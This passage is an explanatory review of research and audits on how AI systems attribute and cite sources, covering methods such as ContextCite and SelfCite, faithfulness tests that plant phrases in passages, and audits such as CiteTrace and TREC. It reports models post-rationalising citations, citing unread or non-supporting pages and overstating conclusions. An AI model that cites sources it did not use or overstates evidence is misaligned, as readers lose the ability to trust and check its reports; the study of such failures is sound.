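Removing one sentence at a time would be simpler, but it can miss sentences that matter when they repeat the same fact. If two sentences both give 20 weeks, removing either one changes little, so both would score near zero. Removing sentences at random drops both in about a quarter of the trials, so the method can detect that the pair matters.

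ContextCite can also show that the model didn't need the documents. If the model can answer from its training, the probability of the answer stays high whatever the software removes, and no sentence gets a high score. If the model based a claim on a sentence that doesn't support it, that sentence should still get a high score. Both results help developers find the cause of an error. However, ContextCite requires extra trials for every statement and, like context-aware decoding, access to the model's token probabilities.

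Later methods try to reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the one-at-a-time version, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original. The smaller that model is, the less closely its scores match the original's.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the model's attention heads. Averaging all the heads gives unreliable results because they do different jobs. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head gave most weight to the distances of the field goals, while two others gave weight to apparently unrelated words. The researchers therefore learn a coefficient for each head from removal trials on a set of examples. For a new statement, the score of a source is

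score = sum over heads of (head's coefficient × attention to the source)

The method requires no new trials, and it was about as accurate as methods that run trials for every statement and several times more efficient. It can also trace an answer to the reasoning that a model writes beforehand. This matters for current assistants because a fact may pass from a document into the reasoning and then into the answer. Removing the document but keeping the reasoning may then appear to make no difference to the answer.

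### Training models on the removal test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal as a reward. If the cited sentences matter, the statement should become less likely without them, and it should stay likely if they are all that remains. The two scores are

- probability drop = ln(p with all text) − ln(p without the cited text)
- probability hold = ln(p with only the cited text) − ln(p with all text)

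Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 when it has the whole document, 0.05 when the cited sentences are removed, and 0.4 when it has only those sentences. Removing the cited sentences lowers the statement's natural log probability by 2.30 (the drop), and keeping only those sentences changes it by −0.22 (the hold). The reward is the sum of the two, 2.08, so no person or outside model has to judge the citation.

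Chuang and colleagues applied SelfCite to LongCite-8B, which scored 73.8 for citation quality when they ran it themselves. Generating up to ten alternative citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the score to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations worked about as well, at 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1. On one set of questions, the model learned to cite too much text because the better examples in its training data also tended to be longer. Adding random nearby sentences to the worse examples removed this difference in length and raised the score on that set from 60.5 to 71.5. They report that SelfCite came very close to the early 2025 version of Anthropic's Citations feature.

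They also ran ContextCite on the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 19.7 when asked to write its own citations. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 trials per statement and 68.9 with 256. Some of the difference comes from the model's trouble with the citation format, but the result suggests that the model was often using the right sentences without being able to cite them.

All these scores measure whether the cited text supports the answer. They rose when the method selected text that the model had used, so the text that supports an answer must often be the text the model used. The scores don't measure how often the two differ.

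### Faithful citations

A faithful citation points to a source that the model used to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions: the document was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. By this definition, a citation can't be faithful if the system found the source after writing the answer.

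Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" as an example. One document gives Berlin as the capital, and another covers only Berlin's nightlife. A model might take the answer from the first document and cite it. It might also generate the answer from its training, then search for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The reader sees an identical answer in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation. It can also produce a wrong citation if the model cites the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin".

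To look for this behaviour, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. Because the phrase by itself stated no fact, they reasoned that it should not lead the model to cite the altered passage.

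The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those answers, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The often-repeated figure of "up to 57%" therefore measures how often the model cited a passage altered to trick it, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The experiment covered one model, now more than two years old, in a compressed version that runs on a single graphics processor. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. If it does, a citation of the altered passage might be faithful.

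### A repeat of the experiment with controls

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, with a comparison the original lacked. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

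When the altered passage was relevant but had not been cited before, the model moved its citation there for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates cover every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where they did. The same words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so counting only such answers would raise the rates to about a quarter at most. Most of the gap between 57% and 14% must come from something else, such as the choice of model or of planted words.

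The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers had selected them for that reason, so without the planting, the model cited them 100% of the time. After the planting, it cited them somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time. Given the 100% baseline, this high rate doesn't show that the planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11% to 20%.

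A flagged citation also has a more innocent explanation. The researchers had told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain words from the claim, so the model might just have been following that instruction clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often each explanation was right.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points. The agents might behave differently in normal use, because the test gave them fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched for themselves. But the reward did not encourage better citation, since an agent with the right answer received it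 in full even if the citation was wrong.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that produce a citation marker. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with one document, either relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or about something else. The instructions were to cite the document only if it helped. At the end of the answer, they compared the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with its preference for a full stop.

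They then copied the activity of one part of the network from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured

effect = (patched preference − unrelated preference) / (relevant preference − unrelated preference)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one, the difference is 8. If copying one part into the unrelated run raises the preference from −4 to −2, that part accounts for 2/8, or 25%, of the difference.

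The earliest important step was matching "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The network's first layer added information to the name in the document, and later layers passed it to the name in the question. Changing the activity at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Many parts of the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting a single attention head there removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single part could reliably produce a citation. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences, although one might expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from.

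The researchers could also control the behaviour. Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a more strictly selected subset by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. This confirms that the same parts are involved, but amplification is far from a practical fix.

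This is good evidence that matching names plays a large part in one small model's citations, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the fact itself. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell the two cases apart. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't tell whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory. Larger models and models trained specifically to cite may work differently.

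### Whether faithfulness matters if the source supports the claim

People often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, which is fine if the reference is good. It is also fine for a model to do this when the reader checks the citation. If an employee opens the current handbook and reads that parents get 20 weeks of leave, it makes no difference to her whether the model got the figure from the handbook or from its training.

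Whether a system answers from documents or from memory matters to someone who wants to know how it will do on other questions. Suppose two systems answer 1,000 questions about company policies, 100 of which concern policies that have changed since the models were trained. One system answers from the current documents, while the other answers from memory and then attaches the closest match. On the 900 questions where the policy hasn't changed, both give right answers with supporting citations, so checking whether the citations support the answers won't reveal a difference. On the other 100, the first system gives the new rule and the second gives the old one, with a citation that contradicts it or leads to an outdated document. A developer who tested only the 900 would expect no errors from either system, but the second would get a tenth of all the questions wrong.

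Real systems are rarely so extreme, since most recent models follow plausible passages. But the example shows why a high rate of supported citations on familiar questions is weak evidence of how a system will handle new or changed facts.

Wallat and colleagues also argue that in law and medicine, judging whether a long technical document supports a claim can take expert knowledge, so a reader without it might at least want to know that the model used the document. But a model can misread a document it uses, so a faithful citation doesn't replace an expert's check.

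Developers can test whether a model is relying on memory by altering a fact in the source, as Longpre and colleagues did. If they change 20 weeks to a plausible 22 in a test copy of the handbook, and the model still answers 20 and cites the handbook, the citation isn't faithful.

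## Checking citations, and what audits have found

Someone who audits citations sets aside how the model arrived at its answer and checks only whether the cited sources support it. The work has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Open every source that the answer cites for each claim.
3. Judge whether the source supports the claim.
4. Count the claims and citations that pass.

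Checking the citations in one short answer is simple enough, but auditors who check thousands of answers need rules for what counts as a claim, who judges it and what to do with a page that won't open. Those rules can change the result considerably.

### Citation recall and precision

The two standard measures come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.

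| Claim | Cited source | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees get 20 weeks of leave | Current handbook | Yes |
| The leave also covers adoption | Family formation policy | Yes |
| The leave also covers adoption | Staff notice about an adoption charity | No |
| Employees qualify after a year's service | Current handbook | Yes |
| The company pays full salary throughout | Guide to sick pay | No |
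| Employees must give eight weeks' notice | Family formation policy | Yes |

Four of the five claims have a source that supports them, so recall is 80%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Some researchers combine the two into one score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here.

An assistant that cited a hundred pages after every sentence could have perfect recall but very low precision. If it instead made ten claims and cited only one, correctly, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%. When measuring recall, Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude only the assistant's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

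A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts as correct if the sentence's citations together support all of it. In one example, an answer states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count as correct because the two pages together support the whole sentence. If they left any part of it unsupported, neither would count.

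The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead gives half credit for partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a three-sentence answer. One source partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Precision is therefore 1.5/2, or 75%, and recall is 1.5/3, or 50%. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the same answer would get 50% precision and 33% recall.

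Auditors must also decide which sentences a citation covers. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one citation at the end. TREC automatically treats the first two sentences as unsupported. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply the citation to all three. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs annotators to look for citations in earlier paragraphs and in the list of references as well. If the source supports all three sentences, they all pass under the rule in *Cited but Not Verified*, but only the last one passes under TREC's.

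### Entailment models and model judges

People can check a few thousand citations, but large audits need software. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) needed about 80,000 judgements for *DeepTRACE*, more than they could afford to pay people to make.

One way to check a citation is to use an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The auditor supplies the source as the first text and the claim as the second. "Employees with a year's service get 20 weeks" does not entail "All employees get 20 weeks", so a good entailment model should reject that citation. These models need little computing power, but many can process only a short passage at a time, so other software has to find the relevant part of a long page first.

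Most recent audits use a model judge instead. They give a general-purpose language model the source, the claim and written instructions, and the model returns a label such as "full support", "partial support" or "no support".

Thakur and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems. On 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages that the assessors judged from scratch, the two chose the same one of three labels 56% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

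kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o and the assessors would agree about 34% of the time by chance, given how often each used each label. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors.

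On another set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The higher agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o is a better judge, because people tend to accept a suggested answer unless it is obviously wrong.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong. Another person re-examined 537 of the disputed cases. Among those the original assessor had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. The assessors had sometimes missed a sentence in the middle of a passage, or apparently relied on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a long sentence.

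Model judges are better at comparing systems than at deciding individual cases, because many of their errors average out. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, was above 0.79 between GPT-4o's rankings and people's. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that a newer judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also ranked systems much as people did, but its scores on single questions were noisier.

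A judge's errors also distort the measured rate of bad citations. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad citations but wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 30% of citations are bad, the measured rate will be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If only 5% are bad, it will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. As assistants improve, the judge's mistakes could make up a growing share of the failures that auditors report.

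### Pages that won't open

Auditors can't open some cited pages because links break, publishers charge for access and many sites block automated visitors. If an auditor can open 80 of 100 cited pages and 56 of those support their claims, precision is 70% if the other 20 are excluded and 56% if they count as failures.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of links that their software couldn't read, partly because readers probably couldn't open them either. But a link that readers can't open should arguably count as a failure, since they can't use it to check the claim. Onweller and colleagues report working links as a separate measure, so readers of their audit can distinguish broken links from other citation failures.

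Missing pages matter even more in CiteTrace, the largest audit here, which is built from 1,271,046 citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that their software retrieved the pages for 63.2% of them. They excluded code fragments and other text they couldn't assess, which left 761,495 citations to judge, about 60% of the total. The source failed to support the claim in 30.6% of those. The overall failure rate would be 18% if every unjudged citation were good and 58% if every one were bad.

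Neither extreme is likely, but the pages weren't missing at random. The software failed on 67.9% of forum pages and 55.0% of blogs and social media pages. Because these are often poor sources, Seo and colleagues conclude that the failure rates they report are lower bounds. They may not be, because the study also lost many PDF files from official bodies and researchers, which Seo and colleagues acknowledge makes the share of unsuitable sources look too high. Nobody knows whether the missing pages would raise or lower the share of claims that don't match their source.

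Some of these links had stopped working. The share of citations to unreachable pages ranged from 2.1% to 15.5%, depending on the model, and was highest for Google's two models. GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, but at an address that had gone offline in June 2025, so a reader who followed the link in 2026 could not have checked it there.

### What CiteTrace found

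Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. The subjects included medicine, law, programming, personal finance and cooking. They chose communities where answers require expertise and companies have an interest in influencing them. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models from five companies. All the models had web search, and the researchers didn't tell them how to cite or which sources to prefer.

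Their measure of fidelity is how well the answer reflects the cited page. The judge, GPT-4o mini, put each citation into one of five groups:

- Supported, 61.2%: the source supports every claim.
- Amplified, 7.1%: the answer leaves out an important qualification.
- Contradicted, 1.1%: the answer reverses the source or turns a cautious statement into a certain one.
- Misattributed, 6.1%: the source has only loosely related evidence.
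- Fabricated, 24.5%: the source supports none of the claims.

Only the last two groups count towards the 30.6%. In most of these cases the judge didn't find the claim on the cited page, though Seo and colleagues describe these citations as distorting their sources. If the amplified and contradicted claims also counted as failures, the rate would be 38.8%.

A claim labelled "fabricated" can still be true. One answer correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network called YOLO but cited a tutorial that didn't include those details, which came from the original research paper. Another answer, from GPT-5, said that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled this fabricated, and a keyword search for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections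 and 921,000 deaths, so a careful reader would probably accept that it implies the 99.4% figure.

The judge's fidelity labels for 200 citations agreed closely with the majority vote of three people, with a kappa of 0.86, much higher than in the TREC comparison. But the researchers drew 140 of the 200 from the supported and fabricated groups, where agreement is easiest, and a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. The COVID-19 example suggests that the judge can still be too literal when a claim requires arithmetic.

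### Source suitability

A cited source can support an answer and still be a poor source. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 closely repeated a passage from a fitness company's blog. The blog supported the whole answer, but a blood service or a hospital would be a better source for a medical question.

CiteTrace measures this as source suitability. It uses a grid that scores six types of source from 1 to 5 for each of ten subjects, and scores of 1 or 2 count as failures. Wikis and forums get 5 for programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow are authoritative, and 1 for medicine. A panel of 100 specialists and researchers, ten per subject, rated the combinations independently, and their scores were close to those in the grid.

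By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% in other subjects. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of all the sources, and company pages another 21.1%.

The grid is based on the type of source, not the individual page, so a careful article on a cardiologist's own blog fails while an outdated page from a health ministry passes. Suitability can therefore help flag problems with a system's choice of sources, but it can't show whether a particular page is reliable.

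A third test compares the source's purpose with the question's, so a sales page cited for a factual question would fail. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test. About 53% failed at least one of the three tests, as calculated from the overlaps that Seo and colleagues publish.

The models whose answers best matched their sources often chose less suitable sources. The last column of the table counts answers that failed at least one of the three tests.

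| Model | Doesn't match source | Unsuitable source | Checked citations per answer | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 7.2 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 94.0% |
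| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 8.8 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.8% | 14.2% | 6.4 | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 11.8% and 34.5%. A blog post written for the public may be easier to paraphrase accurately than a government table, but the audit didn't test this.

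The trade-off seems avoidable. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro use the same search system, but the reasoning version had far fewer claims that didn't match their source (18.0% versus 34.1%), and its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 points higher. Google's models were mediocre on both measures, so doing badly on one doesn't necessarily mean doing well on the other.

How the researchers matched text to citations may also explain part of the gap between companies. Anthropic and Google return the passage that belongs to each citation. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took two sentences around each marker, which could include a claim that the citation wasn't meant to cover. This might exaggerate those three companies' failure rates. It can't explain the whole gap, because Google's rate was 31.9% and Anthropic's was 12.9%, even though both return the cited passage.

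Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variance between ten models' average citation-quality scores to the provider. This does not show that choosing the right company would solve most of the problem. Every model's answers contain both good and bad citations, and which model wrote the answer explains only about 9% of the variation in fidelity between individual citations.

### From single citations to whole answers

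A modest failure rate per citation can affect most answers. If each citation has a 30.6% chance of failing to match its source, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of ten fails is

1 − (1 − 0.306)^10 = 0.974

or about 97%. For a 90% chance that all ten are good, each citation would need to be right about 99% of the time.

Failures aren't fully independent, so the simple formula overstates the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a failure rate of 13.1% and averaged 12.7 checked citations per answer. By that formula, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one failure, but Seo and colleagues found failures in 62.9%, which is still high. Failures probably cluster in difficult answers, leaving more of the others clean, and answers with few citations also lower the rate.

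*Verified Misguidance* gives two figures for the share of users who meet at least one misleading citation: "up to 96%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the introduction and discussion. The results for individual models support 96%, since the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast reached 96.1% and three other models were at 94% or 95%. The average across the ten models is 87.6%.

Both numbers are shares of answers with a citation the researchers could check, not shares of users. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it accurately cited one unsuitable blog among a dozen good sources, though its reader might still be well informed.

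### Accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews

Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes an analysis the AI startup Oumi did at the Times's request. Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026, and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds.

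Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't completely support also rose, from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and completely supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Right but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

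Readers were less likely to get a wrong answer in February than in October, but they were also less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer from the links.

In one error, Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the right year was 1986. One of its three links was a Facebook post that didn't give a date, another was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the hall's website, which lists him as a member.

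Google said that the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI built SimpleQA to test models without internet access, using questions that at least one model had failed. Oumi also checked the answers with its own model, HallOumi, which makes mistakes. Google's system can give different answers to the same question seconds apart.

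These are good reasons not to apply the 9% error rate to all Google searches, but they do less to explain the change in support. Errors in the answer key affect whether an answer counts as right, but not whether a linked page supports it, and Oumi asked the same questions both times. Gemini 3 may have answered more often from memory and then linked to related pages, or it may have added details that the pages didn't cover. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

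### Research agents

Research agents write long reports, which give them more chances to cite badly. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. About half the questions were on debated topics, and the rest came from specialists. Among the research agents, the share of citations that supported their statements was lowest for Gemini (40.3% in the paper's text, but 50.3% in its results table) and highest for GPT-5, at 79.1%. In ordinary search mode, GPT-5 scored 31.4%.

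They also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the report cited them. It was 12.5% for GPT-5's research agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's result is hard to reconcile with its citation precision of 58.0%. Both figures could be right only if nearly all its correct citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference between systems is too large to dismiss.

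Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The leading models' links nearly always worked, and more than 80% led to pages on the right subject. The pages supported a smaller share of the cited claims, from 38.9% for GPT-5 mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checks only that a link works and that the page is on the right topic will miss most of these failures.

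As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which page each fact came from. Their method may add to the drop, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching led the models to write longer passages with a single citation at the end, more sentences would count as unsupported.

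The most recent of these audits, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026), looks for "smoothing", meaning conclusions that are stronger than the evidence behind them. One report stated that a method for training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data, but the cited papers showed only that it reduces the problem. A test that looked for some support on a cited page might well pass such a claim.

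Their software extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, while another looks for limits and contrary findings. A model judge scores each conclusion for smoothing on a scale from 1 (none) to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

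These are not rates of false or unsupported claims. The most serious score, which includes outright inventions, was rare. The judge may also be too strict. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions found a material problem in only 62% of the cases the judge had flagged. Two people scoring the same sample gave identical scores 58% of the time, so people can reasonably disagree about how strongly a writer can state a conclusion given the evidence.

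Part of the cause was that the agents had hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts of about 585 characters. Excerpts that short can easily leave out a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone did much less. The instruction is of limited use if the model hasn't seen the qualifications in the full text, and a model given the full text without the instruction may still leave them out.

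### Audits of news, medicine and law

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%.

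In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. The study tested whether the tools could trace a known text to its origin, not whether a citation supports a claim.

For medicine, Seo and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by a group that included all three *ClashEval* researchers. Up to 90% of the medical answers lacked full support from their sources. An answer failed if even one of its statements was unsupported, so this figure should be compared with CiteTrace's rates for whole answers, not with the 30.6% for single citations.

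Legal research tools search curated collections of cases and statutes, so they should have fewer problems with poor sources. Stanford researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source for something the source didn't support. A trustworthy collection evidently doesn't prevent the second kind of error.

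### Why the rates differ

Five models appear in both CiteTrace and the audit by Onweller and colleagues, so the two methods can be compared. The table gives the share of citations or cited claims that passed.

| Model | CiteTrace | *Cited but Not Verified* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.9% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 48.5% |
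| GPT-5 mini | 55.2% | 38.9% |

Every model scored 16 to 28 points lower in the second audit. CiteTrace used single questions, while Onweller and colleagues asked for research reports and applied stricter rules. They failed any claim that the source contradicted or that left the judge uncertain, whereas CiteTrace passed contradicted claims and removed those that the judge couldn't assess. Yet the models rank in the same order in both audits, apart from the two Gemini models. Readers can reasonably use these audits to compare how accurately systems cite, but a rate such as "70% supported" means little without the scoring rules.

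Audit results also depend on the kind of question. SimpleQA questions can be answered with a single fact, Stack Exchange users often want an explanation, and the research questions require the model to combine many documents. A system could do well on one kind and badly on another without the audits being inconsistent.

Many of the audited systems are also out of date. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and found a citation recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. Those figures are still quoted, but the products have since closed or changed completely. The legal tools of 2024 and the systems in the 2025 audits of news, medicine and research agents have also had major updates or successors. Even the ten models in CiteTrace, from spring 2026, are no longer the latest.

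The October 2026 audit by Singha Roy and colleagues covers much newer models than the early audits did, though not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. It also measures something harder, so its results can't show whether basic citation errors have become rarer since 2023. Measuring that would require putting the same questions to old and new systems and judging the answers by the same rules, as Oumi did for Google over four months.

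## When the sources are unsuitable, outdated or planted

Even an answer fully supported by its sources repeats their errors. In a test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, one of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

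Some bad sources are honest mistakes or have gone out of date. Others exist because somebody wants AI systems to repeat them.

### Outdated and retracted sources

A search system can exclude outdated pages if it knows their dates, but retracted papers are harder to catch. When a journal withdraws a paper because of errors or fraud, it normally adds a notice and leaves the text unchanged. Copies on other sites and passages that a search system indexed before the retraction may lack the notice.

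In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of its subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 got all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers, Claude for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6, Perplexity for 5 and Copilot for 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, didn't get all five right for any paper.

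Requiring five right answers is a strict test, and the researchers also marked a reply wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without stating that it was retracted. A more practical measure is how often a tool included the retracted paper in its overview or list without a warning. Copilot did this for 2 of the 15 papers and SciSpace for 8. A low number may only mean that the tool didn't find the paper. The tests ran from June to September 2025, so newer or paid versions may do better. Software could check every paper against a database of retractions before citing it, which wouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

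### Several citations from one source

Five pages that agree are strong evidence only if their writers got the information independently. Suppose parental leave is either 16 or 20 weeks, a reader thinks both equally likely, and each independent page gives the right figure 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. One page that gives 20 weeks makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of 20. Five independent pages that give 20 weeks make them 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, the odds are still 4 to 1, and there is a 20% chance that all five citations are wrong.

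Search engines can recognise word-for-word copies, but AI rewriting makes copies harder to detect. *AI Search Is Being Infiltrated by Content Farms*, a blog post, describes a search for wool dryer balls that turned up citations to a University of Wisconsin study and an MIT report, neither of which exists. Other pages had nearly the same citations in different words, so each looked like independent writing. This is one shopper's experience, so it doesn't show how common such pages are. Sun and colleagues found that models tend to favour the answer that appears most often in their passages, so copies can mislead the model as well as the reader.

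### A curated collection or the open web

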